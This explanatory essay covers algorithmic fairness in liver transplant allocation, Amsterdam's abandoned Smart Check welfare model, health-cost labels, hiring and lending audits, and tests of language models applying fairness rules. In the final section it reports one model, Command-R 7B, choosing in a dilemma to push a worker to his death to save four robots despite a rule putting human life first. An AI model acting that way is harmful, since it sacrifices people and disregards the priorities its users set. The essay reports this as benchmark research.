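The *Financial Times* investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that an algorithm would determine her place in the queue. Doctors could not override her score, and she could not appeal against it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She learned how age affected her chances from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the critical studies.

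NHS Blood and Transplant was reviewing the scheme by March 2025, when British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients and their families to complete a survey. The following month, seven patient organisations published a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for the public to see how it works. They also wanted the review to reconsider the weight given to age, take account of quality of life, and publish the results of the consultation. Finally, they asked whether the 2022 changes had helped cancer patients.

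The draft recommendations, which NHS Blood and Transplant presented to patients in September 2025, largely met these demands. *NLOS*, PSC Support's reply to the draft, describes a simpler score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors alongside UKELD. The new scheme should not use age "as an unadjusted variable", patients should have a way to appeal, and a calculator should let people work out scores themselves. The review also proposed bringing cancer and variant syndromes into one system, with standard extra points for some diagnoses.

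Moving from benefit to need is a smaller change than it sounds, because the old score depended so little on survival after a transplant. Adding quality of life could matter more. Health economists often use it to favour treatments that lead to a healthier life, which can disadvantage disabled people. Here it would instead give higher priority to patients for whom waiting is especially hard. But PSC Support, which represents people with a chronic bile duct disease, agrees with the review that doctors lack validated tools for measuring this.

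The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score and still included age. In the December 2025 issue of *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote both of the critical studies. PSC Support wants doctors to keep their discretion over livers donated after the donor's heart has stopped until the new system is shown to be fair, because some centres have used that discretion to help patients whom the score disadvantages. It also points out that NHS Blood and Transplant had left some agreed changes to the scheme unimplemented for more than five years.

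## Why did Amsterdam's fair welfare algorithm fail?

The liver scheme set no limit on how differently it could treat age groups, and researchers measured its effect on younger patients only after it was running. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, against a chosen fairness criterion before it screened any live applications. The model failed, and the city repaired it before the live trial in 2023. The repaired version failed in that trial, and the city abandoned it.

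When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and refers anything suspicious to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, but more than half the time they find nothing wrong. The Smart Check algorithm was supposed to take over the caseworker's initial review and refer fewer people, with investigators finding problems in a larger share of those cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

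Amsterdam knew the risks of welfare algorithms from two earlier Dutch cases. Risk profiling in the national childcare benefits system had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) discusses the other case, in which a court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a welfare surveillance system, violated human rights.

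Amsterdam's fairness constraint had a good chance of working. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city audited the system for bias, consulted academics and welfare recipients, and chose a type of model that people could inspect. The city also ran journalists' tests for them on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. By its own rough estimate, it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

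### Sharing out the wrongful investigations

Smart Check scored each application using 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The algorithm learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was partly a matter of interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the algorithm could learn to flag that group too often.

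The city wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall equally on all groups. It measured this burden by dividing the number of people the model wrongly flagged in each group by the total number of people in that group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls this the false positive share. The false positive rate instead divides by only the number of people in the group whose applications needed no investigation. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much the choice of measure matters.

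| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. Amsterdam rejected the last measure, which resembled the one Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, on the grounds that it concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

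The city's criterion also has a weakness, because equalising the share of each group that is wrongly flagged puts innocent applicants at greater risk if their group has more recorded problems. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had applications that needed no investigation. A model that wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group would have met the criterion exactly. But among applicants who needed no investigation, it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch and only 26% of the Dutch.

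### The first test and the repair

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

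The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which few institutions do before they automate a job. The caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite pattern, affecting Dutch nationals and women more often.

To repair the model, the city reweighted the training records. It gave less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant's file had needed investigation, and more weight to those in which it had not. For Western applicants, it did the reverse. In testing, the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city reported in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic.

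Reweighting sets no limit on disparities in a model's decisions, so Amsterdam's only evidence that it had met its own criterion came from the test.

The city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality, so the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. It had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because its analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that the model could still discriminate against women with a migration background, even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

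The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially. Narrowing one gap does not always widen another, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it says that mathematics guarantees this kind of trade-off. A simpler explanation here is that flags against non-Dutch applicants were already right more often, and a model that flags fewer of these applicants will usually drop the weakest cases first, so the remaining flags are right even more often.

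### The live pilot

The city then piloted Smart Check on incoming applications, and the model processed nearly 1,600 of them. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrong flags for Dutch nationals | More for women |
| Original model, in testing | 30% more likely for non-Dutch, nearly twice as likely for non-Western | 14% more likely for men |
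| Reweighted model, in testing | Almost equal for Western and non-Western | Still more for men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | More for Dutch nationals | 22% more likely for women |

The bias had reversed and was now in the same direction as the caseworkers' mistakes. Smart Check also missed its other targets. It increased the number of investigations, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigating than those the caseworkers flagged.

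It is unclear how the model compared with caseworkers during the pilot because accounts differ. The Pulitzer Center story says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison is with caseworkers' earlier performance on other people's applications.

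The algorithm probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real ones needed investigation, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. An application that scored 56% would then have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. To flag only applications with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have had to set the cut-off at about 94%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was probably too low, and that raising it would have been easy.

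### Why did the bias change direction?

A higher cut-off would have produced fewer wrong flags, but the cut-off does not explain why they fell on different people. Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause.

The reweighting may partly explain the pilot results. A shift like the one in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues would have moved flags from non-Western applicants to Western ones, which fits the change by nationality. But in testing, the reweighted model had treated the two groups almost equally and still wrongly flagged more men than women. The same model produced different results in the pilot, so the reweighting cannot be the whole explanation.

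Chance could account for some of the difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap of about 22%. If men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, a gap at least that large would still occur about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, a gap at least that large would occur less than 4% of the time. The city also compared groups by age, nationality and other traits, and each additional comparison made it more likely to find a gap by chance.

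The applicants may also have changed. The test covered almost a full year, much of it during the pandemic, whereas the pilot covered a few months in 2023. Or the standard may have changed, since the people checking the flags had to judge which ones were wrong. The experts in the test knew that their findings would not affect anyone, but findings in the pilot could affect real payments.

When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from the published ones. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the overall findings stayed the same.

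The pilot showed that the near-equality in testing did not last and that the model did not do the job better than caseworkers, but not whether reweighting caused the reversal or whether the new bias would have persisted. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, which would have helped to answer both questions but would also have exposed more applicants to a system that the city had reason to think was unfair.

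### Was it right to try?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". From the city's side, this can look like a responsible experiment, because officials said in advance what they would measure, tried the system on a limited number of people, and stopped when it did badly.

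The Participation Council thought the experiment should never have started. This committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others advises the city on welfare, and it first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age. But in March 2022 it called on the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

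The 3% figure is not decisive, because caseworkers already looked for problems in every application and the city was proposing to change who looked first. If the model had found as many problems with fewer investigations, fewer honest applicants would have been investigated. The Council's objection is more persuasive as a criticism of the city's criterion, which limits how unequally wrongful investigations fall on different groups but not how many there are. A system could satisfy that criterion even if it doubled everyone's risk of being wrongly investigated.

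Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) argues that governments should ban risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration, even when a human makes the final decision. Amnesty surveyed 133 academic publications for the report. Its argument is roughly that past records reflect past injustice, so a system that learns from them will single out people who are already marginalised. Such unequal treatment needs an objective justification, and Amnesty finds too little evidence that profiling works. It considers technical fairness methods inadequate because they treat a social problem as a statistical one.

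Amnesty International also objects to the labels, because records often treat an honest mistake as a sign of fraud. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter drafted for Groot Wassink, points out that Dutch law does not distinguish the two either, since it treats every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud.

Smart Check supports part of this case. It was no better at finding problems than the people it was meant to replace, so the city would have struggled to justify any unequal treatment by its results. The pilot fits less well with the claim that profiling inevitably targets marginalised groups, because its bias by nationality ended up against Dutch citizens. One failed pilot also cannot show that every such system must fail, particularly when its cut-off was probably set badly.

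Human review is also disputed. Amnesty International says that it comes too late, because the system has already singled someone out as a suspect. In Amsterdam, one employee first had to confirm that a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. If the first employee dismissed the flag, the applicant might never have known about it. The protection this gave would depend on how willing that employee was to overrule the model.

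People who oppose a ban usually reply that caseworkers are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says that dropping it was "a decision to go back to the analog process", whose biases the city had already measured. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents. This is a fair challenge to anyone who considers the old process the safe option, but it is weaker against the Participation Council. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agrees that the existing system discriminates and says the council has always said so.

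A third possibility is to rely less on models or people to pick out suspicious cases. In May 2026, the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling, and proposed checking random samples or, where possible, everyone. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee responsible, had criticised Smart Check's use of historical records. He told the University of Amsterdam that research shows random sampling is at least as effective as profiling.

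Whether random checks work as well as targeted ones depends on what counts as effective. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 100 random investigations will find about three cases of fraud and needlessly investigate about 97 people. Amsterdam's targeted investigations find nothing wrong a little over half of the time, so they uncover far more problems for the same number of investigations. But random checks spread the intrusion almost equally across groups. If 3% of one group's applications and 6% of another's had problems, and a random tenth of each were investigated, the share of applications investigated needlessly (false positives) would be 9.7% in the first group and 9.4% in the second.

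Even a few random checks could show the city how common problems are in each group, which it cannot learn from cases that caseworkers chose to investigate. The City of Amsterdam letter announces a pilot that adds random checks to those based on suspicion, to find out how much bias affects enforcement. It also acknowledges that the city cannot prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some. The city had promised a report on human bias in its welfare process too, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

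## What can still go wrong when the constraint is met?

Amsterdam's repaired model nearly met its fairness criterion in testing, then missed it in the pilot. A system can also meet its constraint for years and still treat people unfairly, because the constraint covers only what its designers chose to measure.

### A label that stands for the wrong thing

In the best-known example, American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, since sick people generally cost more and insurers have good records of spending. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared its scores with medical records. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about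 the same, so the scores were well calibrated for cost. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Equalized odds would not have fixed this, because rejecting a very ill patient who had cost little would count as correct. Demographic parity would have given Black patients more places, but the algorithm would still have picked the Black patients with the highest costs instead of the sickest.

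The best remedy is to predict something closer to the goal. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on different labels, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 27% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. At the same score, Black patients had been sicker than white patients, and a label that combined health with cost reduced this gap by 84%. (The liver score's five-year limit was a similar problem, since it left out most of what young patients gain.) A better label can still be incomplete. A chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are.

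### Records that contain old discrimination

Even a sensible label can be wrong about particular people. An employer may want to know who deserves an interview, but its records show only who got one. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using data from an earlier experiment in which economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 American job openings. Applicants of different ages had comparable skills and experience. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Fair employers would have called back roughly equal shares, so the records contain a known amount of age discrimination.

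The researchers trained models to predict callbacks and had each model select the top 16% of applicants. They also tried a common repair, which deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. Finally, they corrected the callbacks to remove the estimated effect of age. The table gives the results for one type of model, a random forest. A positive gap means that the false positive rate was higher for younger applicants, so the model selected a larger share of unqualified younger applicants than of unqualified older ones.

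| Training data | Callbacks used to check the model | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | +3.8 points |
| Callback rates equalised | As recorded | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalised | Corrected | +4.2 points |
| Corrected | Corrected | +1.7 points |

An auditor with only the recorded callbacks would conclude that the repair had gone slightly too far and that the model now favoured older applicants, but when measured with the corrected callbacks, it still favoured younger ones. For a neural network, the gap measured with the corrected callbacks was 9.5 points.

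Sariola and colleagues use a small example to show how a correction can change the gap so much. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older applicants got no callback, and the model selected 30 of the younger and 20 of the older. The false positive rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 points. Now suppose 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. Those 15 selections were also mistakes, so the younger group's false positive rate is really 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 older applicants deserved callbacks, and the model selected 15 of them. Those selections were correct, so the older group's rate is really 5 out of 80, or about 6%, and the true gap is about 31 points.

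To correct the callbacks, a program estimated each applicant's chance of a callback as a younger and as an older applicant. It then moved callbacks from younger applicants to older ones until the rates were equal. This was meant to change the decisions that age had most likely determined, but the published algorithm picks the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least. This may only be an error in the write-up, but it makes the exact figures less certain. The models were also weak, ranking an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

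The method also requires knowing the fair callback rate for each group, which employers seldom do. The experiment was designed so that both age groups deserved the same rate, which told the researchers how many callbacks to change. In a real pool of applicants, one group may have more experience, and the fair rates are unknown. The researchers simulated this problem by resampling the data so that 90% of younger applicants but only 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers valued. The random forest trained on equalised callback rates then seemed to favour older applicants by 8 points when measured on the recorded callbacks, but favoured younger ones by 14.5 points on the corrected callbacks. Even the models trained on corrected callbacks favoured younger applicants.

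### Groups within groups

Suppose the 600-place programme adopts demographic parity, and half of the applicants in each group are women. It could fill its places like this:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 250 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 300 of 2,000 |
| Group B | 50 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 300 of 2,000 |
| Total | 300 of 2,000 | 300 of 2,000 | 600 of 4,000 |

The programme selects 15% of A, 15% of B, 15% of men and 15% of women. But women in A and men in B have a 5% chance of a place, while everyone else has a 25% chance. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a more extreme case, in which a system selects only Black men and white women. Such results can occur without anyone intending them. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in later experiments by Kearns and others, common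 fairness methods, including reweighting, often satisfied constraints on single traits but treated people with different combinations of traits very unequally.

The obvious response is to check every combination, but the groups soon become too small. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, which would leave about four of the programme's applicants in each. If an auditor observes selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two subgroups of $n$ people each, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true gap is

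$$p_1 - p_2 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the observed rates are 25% and 15%.

| People in each subgroup | Selected | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 and 150 | 6.5 to 13.5 points |
| 100 | 25 and 15 | −1 to 21 points |
| 20 | 5 and 3 | −15 to 35 points |

With 20 people in each subgroup, an auditor can't tell which one the system favours, so a company that reports "no significant disparity" for such small groups has learned almost nothing about them.

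Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 pairs of subgroups that the system treats identically, about 50 will appear to differ significantly at the 5% level. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of 4.2 million job applications scored by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Across all applications, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 17.6% of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Correcting for the number of tests reduced this to 10.6%. For Hispanic applicants, the same correction reduced the figure from 6.1% to 0.8%.

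Many positions had a disparity against Black applicants that the average across positions had hidden, even though pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from every model it built. The researchers could check only 772 of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, because about 60% of all applicants had no race on record and the analysis required at least 30 who had reported their race.

The best-known remedy for unfairness to people with particular combinations of traits extends the learner and penaliser that Agarwal and colleagues use. Kearns and colleagues add an auditor program that searches a large collection of subgroups for the worst violation, which the learner then has to reduce. Multicalibration does something similar for calibration. Kearns and colleagues prove that no fast method is likely to find the worst subgroup every time, although ordinary machine-learning techniques often can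 in practice. In their test, the method roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large set of subgroups defined by 18 racial attributes. But the 1,994 records described American towns and cities rather than individuals, and the researchers measured the results on the training records.

The method also protects small groups less, because it multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. A 50-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a 1-point gap for 50% of people. This weighting is a reasonable way to avoid reacting to noise, but very small minorities can still face large gaps. More data would help, and an auditor can get it by pooling several years of decisions if the system and its applicants have stayed much the same.

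### Applicants who change

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that an audit's findings about disparities depend entirely on the population it used, which is often the training data rather than the people the system will judge.

A change in who applies can break a constraint even if every score stays accurate. Suppose the 600-place programme satisfies equal opportunity by giving places to half of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and, by lottery, 13% of B's low scorers. The true positive rate is 31% in both groups. The next year, A's applicants are much the same, but the number of people in B with a score of 50% falls from 100 to 20. If the programme keeps the same rule, B's true positive rate falls to 17% while A's stays at 31%.

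The usual remedy is to keep measuring after launch. Narla tested a monitor that adds up small violations, which a reviewer might dismiss as noise in a single check. It allows a gap in selection rates of up to 11 percentage points, adds any excess to a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. With a steady gap of 15 points, each check adds 4 points, so the alarm sounds at the third check.

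Narla tested the monitor only on simulated changes, in which the gap moved 60% of the way back to its size before the repair. These simulations show how the alarm works, but not how often it would be right in a real programme, where small groups produce large random swings. The monitor also raises no alarm for a permanent gap of 10 points. It tracks demographic parity, which an institution can measure as soon as it makes its decisions. True positive rates are much harder to monitor, because a lender waits months or years to learn who repays and never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

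### When lending more makes people worse off

Decisions can themselves change the population. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to a group's credit scores after a lender adopts a fairness constraint. In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying a loan and loses 150 by defaulting. If $\rho$ is the chance of repayment, the expected change in the borrower's score is

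$$\Delta = 75\rho - 150(1-\rho),$$

which is positive only if $\rho$ is above two thirds. The bank has a stricter standard. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it makes money only when $\rho$ is above 80%. Borrowers between these two figures would gain on average from loans that the bank does not want to make, whereas borrowers below two thirds would lose on average.

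In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 200 have a 75% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. One unit of bank profit is what the bank earns from one repaid loan.

| Loans | Who gets them | Average change in the group's score | Bank profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Everyone at 90% | +10.5 | +100 |
| 400 | Everyone at 90% or 75% | +14.3 | +50 |
| 700 | The same 400, plus 300 at 50% | +3.0 | −400 |
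| 800 | The same 400, plus 400 at 50% | −0.8 | −550 |

Without a constraint, the bank makes 200 loans to the small group. Raising that number to 400 helps the group, but at 700 the group gains less than it would without a constraint, and at 800 its average score falls. The bank might still make 800 loans under demographic parity if 80% of a much larger group are good borrowers, because it would lose less money on the small group than it would by turning away profitable customers in the large one.

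Liu and colleagues found this effect in a simulation based on American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, but equal opportunity and unconstrained lending did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the three policies lowered the average. Equal opportunity can still lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint, so it isn't always the safer choice. If the scores understate how well a group repays, the bank starts out lending that group too little, and either constraint is more likely to help.

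They propose dropping the comparison between groups and maximising the disadvantaged group's average improvement, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, that means making 400 loans at a cost of 50 units. This requires a good forecast of how loans affect people, and a mistake in the forecast could hurt the group the policy is meant to help. An average can also hide a lot of harm, since a quarter of the borrowers with a 75% chance of repaying will default and lose 150 points.

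*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) finds that the lender may benefit too if the same people apply again after their scores have changed. Lending to someone at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If that person repays, they come back as a profitable customer, and if they default, the lender can refuse them next time. The lender can therefore gain in the second round by lending to slightly more people than would maximise its profit in the first.

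One test of this used the same type of credit data and a lender that cared partly about its own losses and partly about the rejection rate of the worse-off group. When repayment added 75 points to a borrower's score, giving fairness less than about 19% of the weight was a poor choice, because a higher weight left both the lender and the worse-off group at least as well off in the second round, and at least one of them better off. At about 19%, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change. When the lender instead tried to equalise rejection rates, it also rejected more white applicants, and its second-round losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

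This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out what the lender gives up in the first round. The simulation also assumes that a rejection lowers someone's score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assume no effect and say that the real effect is small compared with that of a default. The paper also warns that judging the system by accuracy alone can make harm to borrowers look like an improvement. In a version where scores could only fall, lending to more Black applicants made the system more accurate in the second round because many of them had defaulted, which lowered their scores and allowed the system to reject them correctly.

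People who are turned down may also face unequal obstacles when they reapply. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, give the example of two rejected applicants, one of whom needs $200 more income to be approved and the other $400. Using mortgage data, they found that rejected women needed to make larger changes than rejected men, even when the model satisfied the usual fairness criteria. Adding a penalty for this gap during training reduced it by more than half, with modest changes in the model's predictions. A version that accounted for how one change affects another, such as higher income reducing a debt ratio, cut the gap by more than 90% but increased the lender's expected losses. Both versions depend on judgments about how hard each change is, and the same rise in income may be much harder for someone who looks after children.

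### Reviewers who override the system

A fair shortlist can still lead to an unfair final selection when people choose from it. If software recommends 300 people from each of two groups, A and B, and reviewers reject 10% of those from A and 30% of those from B, 270 people from A and 210 from B remain.

Unfairness at one stage can also cancel out unfairness at another. Suppose software shortlists 50% of men and 40% of women, and recruiters then interview 40% of the men and 50% of the women on the shortlist. Overall, 20% of each sex gets an interview, but the women whom the software wrongly dropped still don't get one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports a similar case at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that shortlists candidates with software from an outside company. An audit of seven stages of the process found that overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable,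 but this hid substantial disparities. The agency could not fully investigate its system because it lacked key information about how the software matched people to jobs.

Institutions can look for uneven overrides by recording each one, with the reason and the applicant's group, and by checking every stage separately. This works for an organisation as a whole but less well for individual reviewers, because 20 applicants from each group, for example, are too few to tell a reviewer's bias from chance. Banning overrides would also stop reviewers from using them to make the results fairer, as the Danish recruiters seem to have done.

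### The same rejection everywhere

An employer can audit every stage of its own process and still not notice that its rejected applicants are being turned down by other employers too. The pymetrics data cover 156 employers, and 42 of pymetrics' models screened applicants for more than one of them. If a shared model rejects an applicant at one employer, the applicant will also be rejected at the others unless someone overrules the model. Pymetrics also reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect almost a year of applications.

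Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision had been independent with the same chance of rejection, only about 0.02% of people would have been rejected all ten times. That comparison is crude because some people apply mainly for selective jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would predict. By contrast, in an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce.

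Some people might fail repeatedly because they lack skills that every employer wants. To test this, the researchers calculated how each applicant would have done if they had applied for every position. Every applicant would have received at least one positive recommendation. But people would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The data do not show employers' final decisions, so some people with negative recommendations may still have got interviews.

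Group constraints do little about this problem, because every model could recommend exactly 58% of each race and still reject the same people. Employers could use a wider variety of models, or give some places by lottery, as Jain, Creel and Wilson propose. Both changes would spread rejections more evenly without creating more jobs. It is also unclear who would make them. The applicant sees only a series of rejections, each employer sees only its own applicants, and the vendor that could see the whole pattern has little reason to publish it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to require more openness about hiring algorithms and give independent researchers access to the data.

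## Can a language model be trusted to apply a fairness rule?

The pymetrics models turned game results into scores, so anyone with the data could count how often each group passed. A language model can instead read a whole résumé or set of medical notes and write a decision. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that an institute at Duke University was exploring this kind of AI for organ allocation.

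A designer who equalises a scoring system's error rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group can prove that the rates match on the data used to set the cut-offs. A language model's fairness rule may instead be in its training, where developers reward some answers and discourage others, in the prompt that accompanies each case, or in a written policy that the model has to interpret. No formula connects any of these to the decision, so an institution can find out whether the model follows the rule only by testing it.

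Language models can misapply even a simple rule. Murray and colleagues asked three models whether a donated kidney suited a patient. A kidney was suitable if the donor and patient had compatible blood types and differed by less than 12.5 cm in height and 15 kg in weight. With these criteria in the prompt, GPT-4o was right in 88% of trials, Gemini 2.0 Pro in 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 80%. Claude accepted no unsuitable pairs but rejected half of the suitable ones. Adding worked examples made Claude more accurate and GPT-4o less accurate. These models are now old and current ones would very likely do better, but a few lines of ordinary code would have made no mistakes.

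### Rules that go against a model's habits

A rule is harder for a model to follow when it conflicts with what the model would otherwise do. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 moral dilemmas, with and without an explicit list of priorities. One list put minimising harm to people first, then to animals, then to robots. Depending on the model, 14% to 27% of the choices were wrong both with and without the list. For medical dilemmas, the average was 31%.

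Some of these "errors" are what most hospitals would want. When the list required minimising deaths, all ten models would usually divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. But most would not kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five others, although the list required that too. Other errors are harder to defend. In a dilemma about a fire, the list put human life first, but Command-R 7B chose to push a worker off a ledge to save four robots. Its explanation was that the robots could rescue people in future.

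In the benchmark, instructions also seemed to correct many of the models' choices. But the models' average adherence to the priorities, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.01 to 0.05 when the prompt included those priorities, and larger models may behave differently.

### Patients who may have caused their own illness

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) examines what models do when nobody gives them a rule. The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. In the main cases, two patients need the same kidney. One has no harmful habits, while the other used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. The patients are otherwise alike, and the habit makes no difference to their medical prospects. Respondents could choose either patient or have the decision made at random.

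People in an earlier study gave the kidney to the patient without harmful habits 67.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for reasoning models and 24.7% for non-reasoning models. Most configurations chose at random in nearly every trial, and the overall rate of random choice was 82.6%. However, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4-mini chose the patient with the habit about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

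According to Hosseini and colleagues, models rate patients as responsible for their behaviour about as much as people do, but these ratings rarely affect which patient the models choose to receive the kidney. The evidence that models and people give similar ratings is mixed. In one set of cases, their average ratings of responsibility for the behaviour were almost identical (4.43 out of 5 for models and 4.42 for people). But in a separate set that included the choice of patient, models rated responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.9 out of 7, while people rated it at 5.2.

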